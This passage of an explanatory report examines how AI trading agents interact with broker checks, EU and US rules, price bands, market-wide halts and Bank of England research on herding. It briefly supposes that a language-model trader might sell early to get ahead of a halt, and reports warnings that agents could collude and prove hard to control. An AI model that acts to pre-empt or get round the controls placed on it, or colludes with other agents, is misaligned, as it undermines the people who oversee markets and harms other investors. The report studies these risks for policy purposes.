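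Another limitation is that the simulated agents followed fixed rules and could not anticipate the halt. A language model told that its trading will stop after a 3% fall might sell at 2%. The halt's designers should test for this, or at least leave the threshold out of the agent's instructions.

### Checks that the law already requires

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to any broker that trades on an exchange or gives customers access to one. The broker's systems must block an order before it goes out if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, if its price or size suggests an error, or if it is a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

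The rule applies whether a person or a machine wrote the order, but it targets mistakes and orders that a customer can't pay for. The broker chooses the limits, and the rule doesn't require them to reflect the depth of the order book. An order for 17 shares from a funded account would pass every check, and so would the same order from each of 10,000 other accounts. The checks can also fail, even though the law requires them. In August 2012, faulty software at the market maker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

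Europe's equivalent, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. It sets technical standards under MiFID II for investment firms that trade by algorithm. They must:

- test an algorithm before using it and after substantial changes
- limit the price, value and size of orders, and the number of messages the algorithm sends
- disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated trades, until a member of staff switches it back on
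- monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds
- be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once

The last requirement, often called a kill switch, can halt trading without a model call, although RTS 6 doesn't require that falling prices trigger it. Neither the US nor the European rule requires firms to vary their agents' timing. If kill switches at many firms cancelled waiting buy orders at the same time, they would thin the order book, as the automatic pauses did in 2010.

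### When the customer brings the agent

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place. The company states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and warns that their strategies may be difficult to stop in real time.

Such terms determine whether the broker or the customer bears a trading loss, at least until someone challenges them. They do not remove the duty to check orders under Rule 15c3-5, which falls on the firm whose exchange access is used for the order. For a Robinhood customer, that may be the trading firm that bought the order, if it sends the order to an exchange.

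No one has a clear duty to test the agent's judgement. RTS 6 imposes testing and monitoring duties on investment firms, not on private customers who connect a chatbot to their accounts. The broker can say it only passes on orders, and the AI company that it supplied a general tool and never saw the customer's instructions. This division of responsibility is harder to defend when the agent runs in the broker's own app on a model from the broker's list, as Robinhood's newer agents do, though the customer still chooses the strategy.

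In a letter to the SEC dated 23 June, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked about limits on funding and order size, the risk that similar agents herd, and agents that act on false or manipulated information. They requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that date, the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply.

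SEC chairman Paul Atkins seems inclined to regulate new technology flexibly. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he approvingly recalls how the SEC gave electronic trading systems regulatory flexibility in the 1990s. Warner (2026), a US senator, instead asked the Treasury to bring interested parties together, arguing that unclear rules both hold back innovation and put customers at risk.

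### Price bands and market-wide halts

US exchanges have price limits that apply to all traders, including agents. The price bands introduced after 2010, which Wang and Saxena copied in their simulated exchange, keep a large company's share price within 5% of its recent average. For most smaller companies the band is 10%. In the worked example, only 10,000 shares of the 12,000-share order could be sold before the price reached $95, and trading would pause if the price stayed there for 15 seconds. In a smaller company with the 10% band, the whole order would go through. The 2% fall caused by the 4,000-share order would not trigger a pause in either company.

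Bands can also hinder recovery. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Asian markets, the bands triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses in 471 US shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds. With so many securities paused, arbitrageurs struggled to value the funds or hedge their purchases, so some potential buyers stayed away.

Under the market-wide rule, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%, unless less than 35 minutes of the trading day remain. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The earlier version of the rule, based on the Dow, did not stop trading during the flash crash. The current version would have, because the S&P 500 fell more than 8% below its previous close that afternoon. The current rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

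These protections were designed for regular trading hours. Robinhood plans to offer weekend trading in some US shares, subject to regulatory review, and promotes it as a way to act on Saturday's news without waiting until Monday. That wait can be useful, as it probably was after the tariff announcement of October 2025. An agent running around the clock would be most likely to encounter a thin order book when the fewest people are watching and the usual safeguards may not apply.

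#### Selling before the halt

The main argument against halts is that they can cause the fall they are meant to contain. If trading halts when the index is down 7%, somebody who has to sell today and sees it down 6.5% is safer selling now than risking being unable to trade. If enough people do this, their sales push the index to 7%. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this in 1994, and others call it the magnet effect.

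In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main stock index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within about six minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January this took about two minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Worries about China's currency and economy were also driving prices down, so some of the selling would have happened without the rule. The two thresholds were also unusually close together, which left people little time to sell between them.

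Agents could strengthen the effect, because a language model can look up the thresholds and calculate the distance to the next one, and many agents may draw the same conclusion. They could also weaken it if their owners told them that a halt lasts 15 minutes and seldom matters to a long-term investor. Nobody has tested either possibility in a market with language-model traders. Exchanges could reduce the incentive by keeping thresholds secret, as Germany's Xetra has long done for single shares, but liquidity providers would then find it harder to plan for a halt.

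#### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Some exchanges slow trading down instead of stopping it. A speed bump delays incoming orders, so that outdated quotes can change before faster traders trade against them. The US exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 microseconds. This protection may encourage liquidity providers to keep quoting, but so short a delay would not meaningfully slow an agent that takes four minutes to decide, or spread out the orders of a thousand such agents.

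Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. This remains a proposal for US shares, though some European venues run frequent auctions alongside continuous trading. An auction every tenth of a second protects liquidity providers from faster traders, but agents selling over several minutes would sell across thousands of auctions. Auctions would have to be minutes apart to gather enough buyers for those sales, and most traders would find that wait intolerable.

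Most exchanges already hold longer auctions at the opening and close, so an agent that doesn't need to trade immediately can send its orders there without a rule change. The close is probably the better choice, because the E-mini book was deeper then and some of the agents in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment crowded into the opening.

### What authorities are considering

The Bank of England has gone furthest in warning publicly about AI trading agents. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk. He was more worried by 11 November 2026, when he warned in a speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026), that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the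 provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning about liquidity goes beyond the usual concern about herding, because it implies that agents could affect the supply of buyers as well as the selling.

In her June speech, Breeden argued that authorities need to ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what models do, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She raised the possibility of guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. She presented both as ideas for research and did not propose a rule.

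A kill switch for AI agents alone would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. Orders from a customer's agent may look the same as the customer's own once the broker sends them on, although Robinhood's separate accounts would make labelling fairly easy. Stopping all the agents would help if they were mostly selling, but if some were buying the dip, as Gemini sometimes did in Wang and Saxena's tests, the switch would also remove those buyers.

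The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of agents. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Committee also warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster even when each agent works as intended, leaving less time to respond to a shortage of liquidity. Business Quarter adds that questions about liability and compensation remain open, and that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was authorised to do.

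The Bank of England's research on herding is at an early stage. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that, in an April letter to Parliament, the Bank denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach and described simulations it was running. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) followed in June. In this project, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. They will compare these models with managers that follow simple rules and look for the conditions that make decisions more or less alike. The project also aims to study the effects of stress and possible interventions.

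The project could answer some questions that small academic experiments leave open, such as which features of an agent's design matter most. But its stated subject is how managers allocate money, so it may reveal little about whether liquidity providers would keep trading with them. Testing that would require simulated market makers that can withdraw.

Herding is not inevitable. An earlier Bank of England paper, summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, suggested that more personalized investment strategies and better risk management could make firms behave less alike. By October 2026 the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In a useful test, the Bank would ask brokers how many of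 their customers' agents run on the same model, hold the same stocks and check the market at the same time. Brokers that host the agents in their own apps should already have much of that information.
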